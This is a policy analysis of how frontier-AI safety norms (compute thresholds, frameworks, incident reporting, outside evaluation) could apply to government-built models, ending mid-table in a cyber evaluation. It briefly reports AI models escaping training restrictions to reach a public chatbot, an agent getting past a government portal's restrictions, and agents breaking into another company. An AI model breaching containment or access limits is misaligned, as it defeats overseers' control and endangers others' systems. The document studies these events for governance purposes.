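# Safety obligations for frontier AI models built by governments

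## The safety norms written for companies

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Developers train them on huge collections of text, code and images, and the models can then write, do research and operate other software with little supervision. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of the well-known ones. Because the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, companies and legislators have, since about 2023, developed safety rules for those who train these models. The rules were written with companies in mind, but a national laboratory, ministry, state-owned institute or secret military project can also train a frontier model, and a government developer's safety obligations are much less clear. The company rules are the natural place to start because they are the most detailed standard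 available to hold a government to.

### Training computation and the legal thresholds

Most of the laws begin with a count of arithmetic. A model is at bottom a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs text through the model piece by piece, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. The total number of additions and multiplications over the whole run is the model's training computation. A common approximation is

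C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Making a prediction takes about two operations per weight for each token, and working out the correction takes about four more. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the successes, adds to the total.

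Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations and about 12 days to perform 10^25.

The count appeals to legislators for practical reasons. A developer knows the figure before it starts, because it has to book the chips, so a law can take hold before anyone has tested the model. The figure also tracks cost and, loosely, ability, which keeps small firms and university groups out of the net. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 drew the line at 10^26 operations. President Trump has since revoked the order, but its threshold is still the reference point for most American state bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank. California and New York both use 10^26. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on models from 10^25 upward. (The usual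 abbreviation, FLOPs, is a trap. It can also mean operations per second, which is how CSIS spells it out, but the laws count the total for the run.)

The European threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26, and it covered about six times as many models on estimates from the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026 the group listed three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

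Neither threshold is a reliable measure of danger. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed legislators with R1, a strong model that it had reportedly trained very cheaply. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had warned in 2024, when he vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, that small specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. The EU partly addresses the problem by letting its AI Office designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California considered a weaker version of that power and dropped it.

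The amount of computing used to train a model can be measured the same way whether the developer is a government or a company. But the California and New York laws also set an annual revenue threshold of $500 million, which a body funded by public appropriations might never meet.

### Five norms

CSIS compared nine texts, including six American state bills, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The texts have much in common on how a developer should behave, and five norms account for most of that overlap.

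A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give someone serious help in causing catastrophic harm, or cause it on its own. For example, a tester might have the model attack a mock corporate network and see how far it gets. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded from such tests that the company's new model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. All the American bills that CSIS examined cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most add loss of control over the model. The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation.

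A frontier AI framework, also called a responsible scaling policy, is a developer's written rules for testing a model and for what it will do at each level of danger. Without such rules, a test result need not lead to any action. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", the level Astra reached in cybersecurity, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This second rule is especially relevant to governments, because their most dangerous models may never go on sale. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) quotes OpenAI's undertaking to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal group advises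 OpenAI's leaders, who accept or reject the advice under the oversight of a board committee, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

Such documents are now common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies. Because the policies are uneven, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed what twelve of them commit each company to, using 65 criteria that it adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

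Developers publish their frameworks, often with redactions, and issue a transparency report with each new model that states its uses, its limits and the results of the risk assessment. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. Even companies therefore disclose less about models that the public cannot see.

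Incident reporting rules require developers to tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. The American laws call the most serious events critical safety incidents, which include a harmful loss of control over a model. California gives developers 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule. The EU code has four deadlines, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Prompt reports let those affected check for harm. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. Until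 then, the portal's owner had no chance to check what the agent had done. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened individual patient records.

Access for outside evaluators is the least settled of the five norms. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sets out the findings. Legislators in California and New York removed a requirement for an outside evaluator from their bills before passing them, so developers there need only disclose whether they used one. Illinois kept the requirement. The EU code also includes it, but exempts a company that cannot find qualified experts or whose model resembles one already considered safe. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the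 code's working group on technical risk mitigation, argued that companies should not judge the safety of their own models.

### Two companies in 2026

On 20 September 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was training on a search task. OpenAI had meant it to see only a stored copy of the web, but the model found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's account of the company's incident report, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

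OpenAI then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying the halt would last until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences again. Training resumed on 1 October, after eleven days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI planned a new training run to replace the escaped model. Before resuming, the company tightened its security controls and barred internet access for frontier training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes how the company contains models in sandboxed environments during research, then runs alignment tests and monitors them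 closely when it deploys them internally.

This was the company's second halt of the year. OpenAI had earlier stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges the drawbacks: delays to research, a hold on the largest planned training run, and monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computation as the work it monitors.

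So a developer in a fierce commercial race did give up training time for safety, twice. The episode is weaker evidence that frameworks bind developers. The promise to halt in the *Preparedness Framework* depends on a model's level of capability, but a broken safeguard prompted the September stop, and OpenAI itself decided what would count as a repair. The company was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August. During the pause, OpenAI went further in principle. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use, as a goal.

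Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but an evaluator can see the material and tell the public what follows from it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can require redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them.

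That last power mattered three weeks later, when METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

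In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the announcement, SE Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that METR is too small and too close socially to the people it evaluates, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But the November assessment suggests that the arrangement still has some value, because readers can learn from it that evidence is missing and why, which a company's own report might not reveal. The same difficulty would be worse with a classified government model, since the evaluator would need a security clearance and might not be free to say that anything was missing.

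### Promise, contract and statute

A norm such as "test the model before release" can bind a developer as a policy it has announced, an agreement with a buyer, or a legal requirement, and the consequences of a breach differ in each case.

A company that breaks a safety promise risks its reputation. Customers can leave, staff can resign and journalists can quote the promise back at it. The 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments made promises of this kind, and their record is mediocre. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. A separate tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. A company can also revise a promise that becomes awkward.

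A contract binds a supplier more firmly than a promise does, because the supplier cannot change the terms alone. If a defence ministry orders a model and makes payment depend on an outside laboratory's tests, a supplier that skips the tests does not get paid, and the ministry may sue for breach. But the supplier owes this duty only to the buyer, and a buyer in a hurry can usually waive the tests without asking the people whom an unsafe model would endanger.

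An authority the developer did not choose can enforce a statute through fines and lawsuits. California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties, and the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models. Because statutes can be enforced this way, their content is fought over at length, and mandatory outside evaluation was dropped from the California and New York laws as a result.

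In practice the three overlap. Companies sign the EU code voluntarily, but they use it to show that they meet duties the AI Act imposes on them anyway. OpenAI has one document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and another, the *Preparedness Framework*, which it says includes practices beyond what the law requires. Legislators have also begun to write the companies' voluntary frameworks into reporting requirements, so a regulator can end up reading a document that started as a promise.

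All these pressures reach a company from outside. Its customers can go elsewhere, its buyers can withhold payment, and the state can punish it. A ministry that trains its own model may sell nothing, gets its money from the treasury, and is part of the state that would have to fine it, so it is unclear which of these pressures, if any, apply to a government.

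## What makes a model government-built

Which of those pressures apply to a government depends first on whether it is the developer, and that is often hard to tell. Public bodies rent computing from companies, hire companies to manage their laboratories, and lend scientific data to companies that then train models on it. People use "government-built" for all of these arrangements, so it helps to split the term into four tests.

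There are four tests of whether a model is government-built. A public body may fund the training run or supply computing time for it. It may own the computers, the resulting weights, or both. Its staff may run the training, which means choosing the data, starting the run and being able to stop it. It may also decide who gets the finished model and for what use. A ministry that does all of this itself passes all four tests, but most real projects pass only some.

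The tests matter because each safety norm for companies applies to whoever holds a particular power. Only the people running a training job can test the model halfway through or halt the job, as OpenAI did in September 2026. Whoever holds the weights has to protect them from theft. The transparency report that accompanies a release is the responsibility of whoever decides on the release. A body that only provides funding has none of these powers directly, although it can write conditions into a contract.

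When different organisations fund, train and release a model, training and release should matter most in deciding whether it is government-built. For safety purposes, a government is a developer if it trains a model, or if it directs someone else's training and controls what happens to the result, but not if it only pays as a patron or customer.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, whose stated aim is to double the productivity of American research and engineering with AI within ten years. The department contributes 17 national laboratories, several of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of experimental data. The order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

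After a year, the mission consists largely of grants and partnerships. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), from October, reports 297 projects in the first year, including twelve new second-phase awards worth a total of $159 million. The department now calls the technology "Super Intelligence", but the projects are narrower than the name suggests. One simulates an experimental fusion device, another builds a larger database of RNA structures, and a third designs microchips that can survive radiation and extreme cold. None of these is a general-purpose model, so the frontier rules would not apply to them.

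The mission's finances show how hard it can be to tell who is paying. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that eleven companies have promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The companies belong to a consortium whose members intend to contribute computing power, AI tokens, expertise or other support in kind, according to Myshatyn (2026) in *Genesis Mission*. The $2.4 billion is about eight times the $293 million that one of the mission's main funding calls offered to research teams. The comparison is rough because the value of a computing credit depends on what its supplier charges for computing.

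It is also unclear how much new public money the mission has brought in. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced $320 million for AI in science, which its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* presented as the start of the mission's computing platform. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, says the department had "recolored" the money as Genesis funding. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

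For general-purpose models, the department has mostly turned to companies. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (May 2026) reported that the start-up Reflection AI would provide models to the national laboratories, which makes the government a customer. Two months later, the department announced Genesis-Science-1 with another company, Arcee AI, and this model is harder to classify.

### Genesis-Science-1

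Arcee AI makes open-weight models, which anyone can download. Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1*, published on 22 July 2026, describes a "trillion-parameter-class" language model connected to a system that runs long scientific jobs, such as modernising old simulation code or recovering a calculation that stopped halfway. Arcee promised to release it before the end of the year.

Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) gives the fullest account of who does what. Arcee secures the computing, curates the training data, trains the model and handles its release. Government scientists supply research materials after the department's release review. They also choose representative tasks, design evaluations and judge whether the results are sound. Outside contributors can offer data through a portal at Argonne National Laboratory, where a review governed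 by the department selects what the project will use.

The announcements don't make clear whether Arcee will be reimbursed for the computing with public money. Arcee controls the computers under whatever deal it has made for them. Ownership of the weights will matter less than usual because anyone will be able to copy them after release. Arcee runs the training, but the department can heavily shape the model through the data and tasks it supplies.

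The decision to release is the least clear of the four. Arcee says it will conduct the release. The Department of Energy (2026) calls Genesis-Science-1 "its" first open-weight model for scientific research and describes the Genesis models as a "shared public asset". In the department's *About Genesis-Science-1*, Gil calls the model "answerable to the scientists" of the national laboratories, but the announcements do not give those scientists a veto. If a laboratory's tests showed in the week before release that the model could help design a pathogen, it is not obvious who could refuse to publish the weights. The evaluations Arcee describes concern whether scientific work is sound and reproducible, not whether it is dangerous.

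After the release, responsibility for the model's use moves to whoever runs a copy. A national laboratory could keep the model on its own machines for years and retrain it for a specialized field. The department acknowledges that such a laboratory would need its own permissions, evaluations, sandboxing and audit logs, and that the institution responsible for the work must enforce them. A laboratory that retrained the model extensively on classified data would arguably become a developer itself.

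For now, though, Arcee is the developer of Genesis-Science-1 and the department is an unusually close partner, so the government's name on a model is poor evidence that the government built it.

### Public laboratories that train their own models

Argonne National Laboratory also has its own model, AuroraGPT, which comes much closer to passing every test. The project began in March 2024. The laboratory's *Project Overview* lists eight working groups led by Argonne scientists, including one for evaluation and safety. They train the model on Aurora, the laboratory's supercomputer, with computing time from a Department of Energy programme. No outside company trains the model or decides on its release.

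*Aurora* (2025), a paper about the supercomputer, records that a private entity, UChicago Argonne, LLC, operates Argonne National Laboratory under contract with the Department of Energy. At most of the department's laboratories, the government owns the site and pays for the work, while a contractor employs the people who do it. In ordinary speech, Argonne's AuroraGPT is plainly a government model, but American statutes do not make it easy to determine whether the government or the contractor counts as its developer.

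Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, is publicly owned but not under a ministry's direction. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and academics led the project and decided how to release it. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus* that the team published the weights, training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts that rebuild its training data. The team removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even when an archive had collected the page before the owner objected. It also warned users that the model could still produce false or toxic text and needed further testing before deployment.

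Even among public bodies, one can own the computers while another runs the training. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from the computing centre's side. The university teams designed the model and wrote the scripts that launched each job. The centre's engineers kept the Alps supercomputer running, repaired software that blocked training, and moved extra machines to the project so it could meet its deadlines.

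The centre noticed large-scale web crawling from its own network, some of it to check whether sites had opted out. The traffic was so heavy that outside internet providers' systems flagged it as a possible attack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, other scientists using the machine would have lost access to services they relied on. The centre has since tightened its monitoring and procedures. The incident was small, but the centre had to deal with it as the owner of the computers, even though it had not designed the model.

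By contrast, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which belongs to the emirate's government research council and makes the Falcon family of models, has used rented hardware. Its researchers trained Falcon 180B, released in 2023, on chips rented from Amazon's cloud service, and the institute set the licence. Most people would still call Falcon government-built, and they would be right, because a public body paid for the training run, carried it out and decided on the release. Ownership of the computers is the weakest guide of the four tests. Still, a cloud company can cut off a customer, so a government that rents its chips gives a private supplier some power to stop its work.

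None of the four tests fully covers the case of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that the city's government supports. In 2025 the laboratory released Intern-S1, a model for scientific work. Its researchers took Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on five trillion tokens, about half of them scientific. A company had therefore already run the longest stage of the training before a public institute ran the last one. Any laboratory that adapts Genesis-Science-1 will be in the same position.

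### How large the models are

Frontier rules apply above a threshold of training computation, so a government-built model can be too small to be covered. A rule of thumb for estimating training computation is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only a fraction of their many weights to process each token. For these models, N should count only the weights active for each token.

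This makes an enormous difference to a "trillion-parameter" model. Suppose that a developer trains one on 20 trillion tokens with 40 billion weights active at a time:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^24 operations.

That is less than half the European threshold. If every weight is active, the same formula gives 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. Both figures are illustrations, not estimates for real models. The table lists them alongside the public projects.

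| Model | Active weights (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6 × N × D | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 0.8% |
| AuroraGPT-2B | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 0.8% |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Intern-S1, including Qwen3 | 28 billion, after 22 billion for Qwen3 | 5 trillion, after 36 trillion for Qwen3 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 56% |
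| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Illustration: sparse trillion-parameter model | 40 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% |
| Illustration: trillion-parameter model, all weights active | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1,200% |

Whether Intern-S1 is government-built depends heavily on whose work counts. The laboratory's own stage of training used only 8.4 × 10^23 operations, and Alibaba's stage used the rest.

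Hernández-Cano and colleagues added up the operations in each part of Apertus instead of using the rule of thumb, and got a total of 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% more. One reason for the gap is that 6ND leaves out the operations that compare each token with the others around it. At that rate, Apertus would have crossed the European threshold after about 22 trillion tokens, about 50% more than it used.

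On their published figures, none of these public models has reached the European threshold of 10^25 operations, let alone the American threshold of 10^26. This covers only the best-known projects, not every public institute in the world. Genesis-Science-1 could be the first to cross a threshold, but Arcee's announcements don't include its active weights or training tokens. If trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 83 billion active weights to cross the European threshold and 833 billion to cross the American one. Arcee's previous large model was sparse and the new one builds on that model's successor, so the American threshold looks out of reach, at least before reinforcement learning.

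AuroraGPT shows that public plans for a model can far exceed the results. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* announced it as a model with a trillion parameters. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* gives a planned range from 8 billion to 400 billion or more. Training a 400-billion-parameter version, with every weight active, on the 20 trillion tokens the laboratory hopes to collect would take 4.8 × 10^25 operations, well over the European threshold.

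In December 2025, *AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025) presented language models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The training runs used between 64 and 520 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. Foreman, who helps lead the training, describes problems with new and unfamiliar hardware, poor software support, and a file system that other users can slow down.

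A government that gave one model priority over everything else could cross the European threshold of 10^25 operations with hardware it already owns. Foreman also reports that a weather model sustained about 10^19 operations a second across most of Aurora. A language model that matched this rate, which is optimistic, would reach 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 116. Alps is slower. Apertus used just over six million chip-hours, or roughly 3 × 10^14 operations per chip per second. At that rate, all 10,752 of the machine's main AI chips would need five weeks to reach 10^25 and nearly a year to reach 10^26. Neither centre could easily give one project its whole machine for that long, because hundreds of other scientists are waiting to use it.

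### Proposals for a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental work. The commission proposed long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for the supplies they needed. Despite the program's name, companies would have continued to run the training themselves, not handed it to a government laboratory.

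The Genesis Mission's founding order compares it to the Manhattan Project, but it has not become a government programme to build frontier models. Its stated goal is scientific productivity, and it relies on companies for its largest models.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes three ways an American national project could begin. The government could nationalise the existing developers, start its own project, or form a partnership with companies. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, and they think a national project would be unacceptably dangerous. They point out that a partnership might later turn into full state control, in which case the four tests would give different results for the same model at different dates. A company could train the model under its own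 safety framework, and a ministry could later take over the weights without taking on the company's safety commitments.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the big AI companies. His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for a group of countries that share the cost in tiers. His first reason is cost. He estimates that by 2030 a single training run could reach 10^29 operations, a thousand times the American threshold. That would take tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, more than most companies could risk. The United States also depends on its allies, above all for the Dutch and East Asian firms that supply and make advanced chips.

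Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, and last on feasibility. A purely national project comes first only on security, and last on peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse by its own operators. These rankings are one scholar's judgements, offered as a contribution to a debate he regards as open. His case for the allied project is weakest on safety. Involving more governments could create more chances to object to a reckless run, but it could also mean that nobody feels responsible for stopping it. Belfield himself notes that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overruns.

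The label "government-built" would be less informative for a model built jointly by allied governments. Several governments would pay, a company might run the training, and a committee of states would decide how to use the model, so each could plausibly tell an inspector that another was the developer.

The US government could take control with much less formality through the Defense Production Act of 1950. The first part of the Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of their other business. Barnett and Scher mention the Act as a possible way to draw American developers into a national project. The top priority rating that the commission wanted for AI supplies also comes from the first part of the Act.

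Suppose the president orders an AI company to set aside its commercial work and train a model that finds flaws in foreign military networks. The company's engineers train the model on the company's own chips, the government pays, and only the government may use the result. If the order also fixed the deadline, the engineers might no longer be free to stop for a safety problem, as OpenAI's engineers did. The government should then count as a developer, even though it didn't train the model itself, because it would have taken over the decisions that safety depends on.

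### What secrecy hides

If a defence ministry trained a model with its own cleared staff in a guarded data centre and kept the weights there, the model would pass all four tests more clearly than any real project described here. But outsiders could not apply the tests, because the budget, machines, people and decisions would all be classified.

The public record is not enough to establish whether such a model already exists. Barnett and Scher list the risk of secret projects, and how to detect them, among the open research questions. They suggest tracking chip shipments, monitoring data centres and the power grids around them, and noticing when experts stop publishing or disappear from public view. These methods work best on very large projects. A run of 10^29 operations that drew five gigawatts would be hard to hide from satellites or an electricity company.

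A run just over the legal thresholds would be far easier to conceal. At the per-chip speed achieved in training Apertus, about 32,000 chips could reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in four months, and about 3,200 could reach the European threshold of 10^25. Coles and colleagues note that countries and companies have announced data centres with 100,000 chips. A military run at the American threshold would need about a third of the chips in one of those, and a run at the European threshold about 3%. The fact that no secret frontier-scale model has been discovered is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

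## Voluntary commitments and the state laboratories that have made them

Two public laboratories that work in the open have made voluntary safety commitments. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi signed the same pledge as OpenAI and Google in 2024, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote a frontier AI framework and publishes tests based on it. Most other voluntary commitments are written as if every signatory were a company. A secret military project is unlikely to make public promises about safety.

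### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen developers signed at the start. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The UK government's press release called all sixteen signatories "AI tech companies", although one of them, the Technology Innovation Institute, is a government research body. The copy of the pledge in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, is titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* and uses the broader term "organisations", which allowed a public body to sign.

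The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Each developer sets its own risk thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate, and can give that government details too sensitive to publish.

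This arrangement makes sense for OpenAI because the American government is separate from the company and has its own reasons to question it. But the institute's home government also owns it, so when the institute consults Abu Dhabi about a threshold or privately reports a worrying test result, nobody outside the state is informed.

The signature has had little visible effect. By December 2025, METR's survey of frontier safety policies covered twelve developers, including G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that also signed at Seoul, but not the institute. G42's framework sets thresholds for biological threats and offensive cyber abilities, so local conditions can't explain the omission.

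The institute could argue that the commitments do not yet bind it, because they apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Training Falcon 180B took only 38% of the computation at the European threshold, and the Falcon models that the institute released in the year after Seoul had at most 34 billion weights. But a framework is most useful before a developer reaches the frontier, because the developer has to decide in advance which test result would make it stop.

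### Pledges in China and Europe

In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about what their models can do, and support research on frontier risks. These commitments are more about how a company organises its work than about when it should hold a model back. The state was involved as host, since the alliance's secretariat is based in a research academy under the industry ministry, but it made no commitments about any models of its own.

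Any provider of a general-purpose model can sign the EU's code of practice, and a public authority can be a provider under the AI Act, so a national laboratory could sign. The European Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no ministry or national laboratory. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

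Still, a public developer can use the code. The universities behind Apertus published a document about the code alongside the model's weights. Their case was easy because the safety chapter is meant for models that pose systemic risk, and Apertus was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

### The Shanghai framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a better test of whether a state-backed developer can adopt company norms. It wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They published version 1.0 in July 2025 and have since revised it as Framework 2.0. (The Chinese government has a document with a confusingly similar name, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the country's internet regulator guided that project and two bodies under the regulator released the result.)

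*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the six stages of Framework 2.0. A developer first identifies how its model could do harm through misuse, accidents, loss of control or wider effects on society. It sets thresholds, analyses the model before and after release, and judges the results against the thresholds. It then reduces the risks and makes someone responsible for overseeing the process.

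The framework's thresholds pair a red line, which marks an unacceptable outcome, with a yellow line, which is an early warning that the developer should tighten its safeguards. The framework sets specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Together, the American bills and the EU code cover all four areas.

In the laboratory's first evaluation report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the two lines divide models into three zones. A model in the green zone can go into routine use with continued monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is red, the developer should suspend its development, deployment or both. As written, this is about as strict as OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level.

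Whether a model falls in the red zone depends on more than its test score. Suppose a model can correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure for growing a dangerous virus (its enabling capability). The danger also depends on whether anyone able to use the advice wants to cause an outbreak (the threat source) and whether the model runs under supervision (the deployment environment). Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor, societal resilience, which here would include how quickly hospitals could detect and contain the disease. The method is sensible, but it leaves much to the developer's judgement. A state laboratory that wanted to release a model could justify a lower risk rating by assuming that there are few attackers and that hospitals would respond well.

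Many of the procedures in Framework 2.0 rely on the developer being able to restrict access to a model, watch for abuse or withdraw it. The laboratory loses these abilities when it releases an Intern model, because it publishes the weights. Concordia therefore wrote a companion framework for open-weight models, this time with Z.AI, the company that signed at Seoul under the name Zhipu. Its main recommendation on thresholds is that tests before release should trigger a warning sooner, because a developer can't correct a mistake afterwards.

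The companion leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse. They intend to add it if such evidence appears. Their reasoning is open to doubt, because OpenAI had monitors and staff to stop the model that escaped in September 2026, and someone who downloads a similar model may have neither.

### Testing other developers' models

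The 2025 evaluation report placed every model it tested in the green or yellow zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion. The report could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, which Concordia tested.

The second edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), released in February 2026, updated five of the original seven risk areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The team ran no new tests in the other two areas, biological and chemical risks and collusion between agents. It chose 13 models from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, Tencent, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

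The report gives cyber scores for ten of them. Each model controlled an agent with ordinary hacking tools and had up to five attempts at each of 32 tasks. The easiest tasks involved one machine with a known flaw. Others hid the flawed machines among sound ones, or made the agent break into one machine to reach the next. In the last group, a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious traffic, protected the target. The total score is

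S = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D,

where each letter stands for the average score in one group of tasks. The table shows the three highest totals.

| Group of tasks | Number | Weight | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one flawed machine | 17 | 0.2 | 0.590 | 0.410 | 0.350 |
| B: several machines | 7 | 0.3 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.260 |
| C: a chain of machines | 5 | 0.3 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
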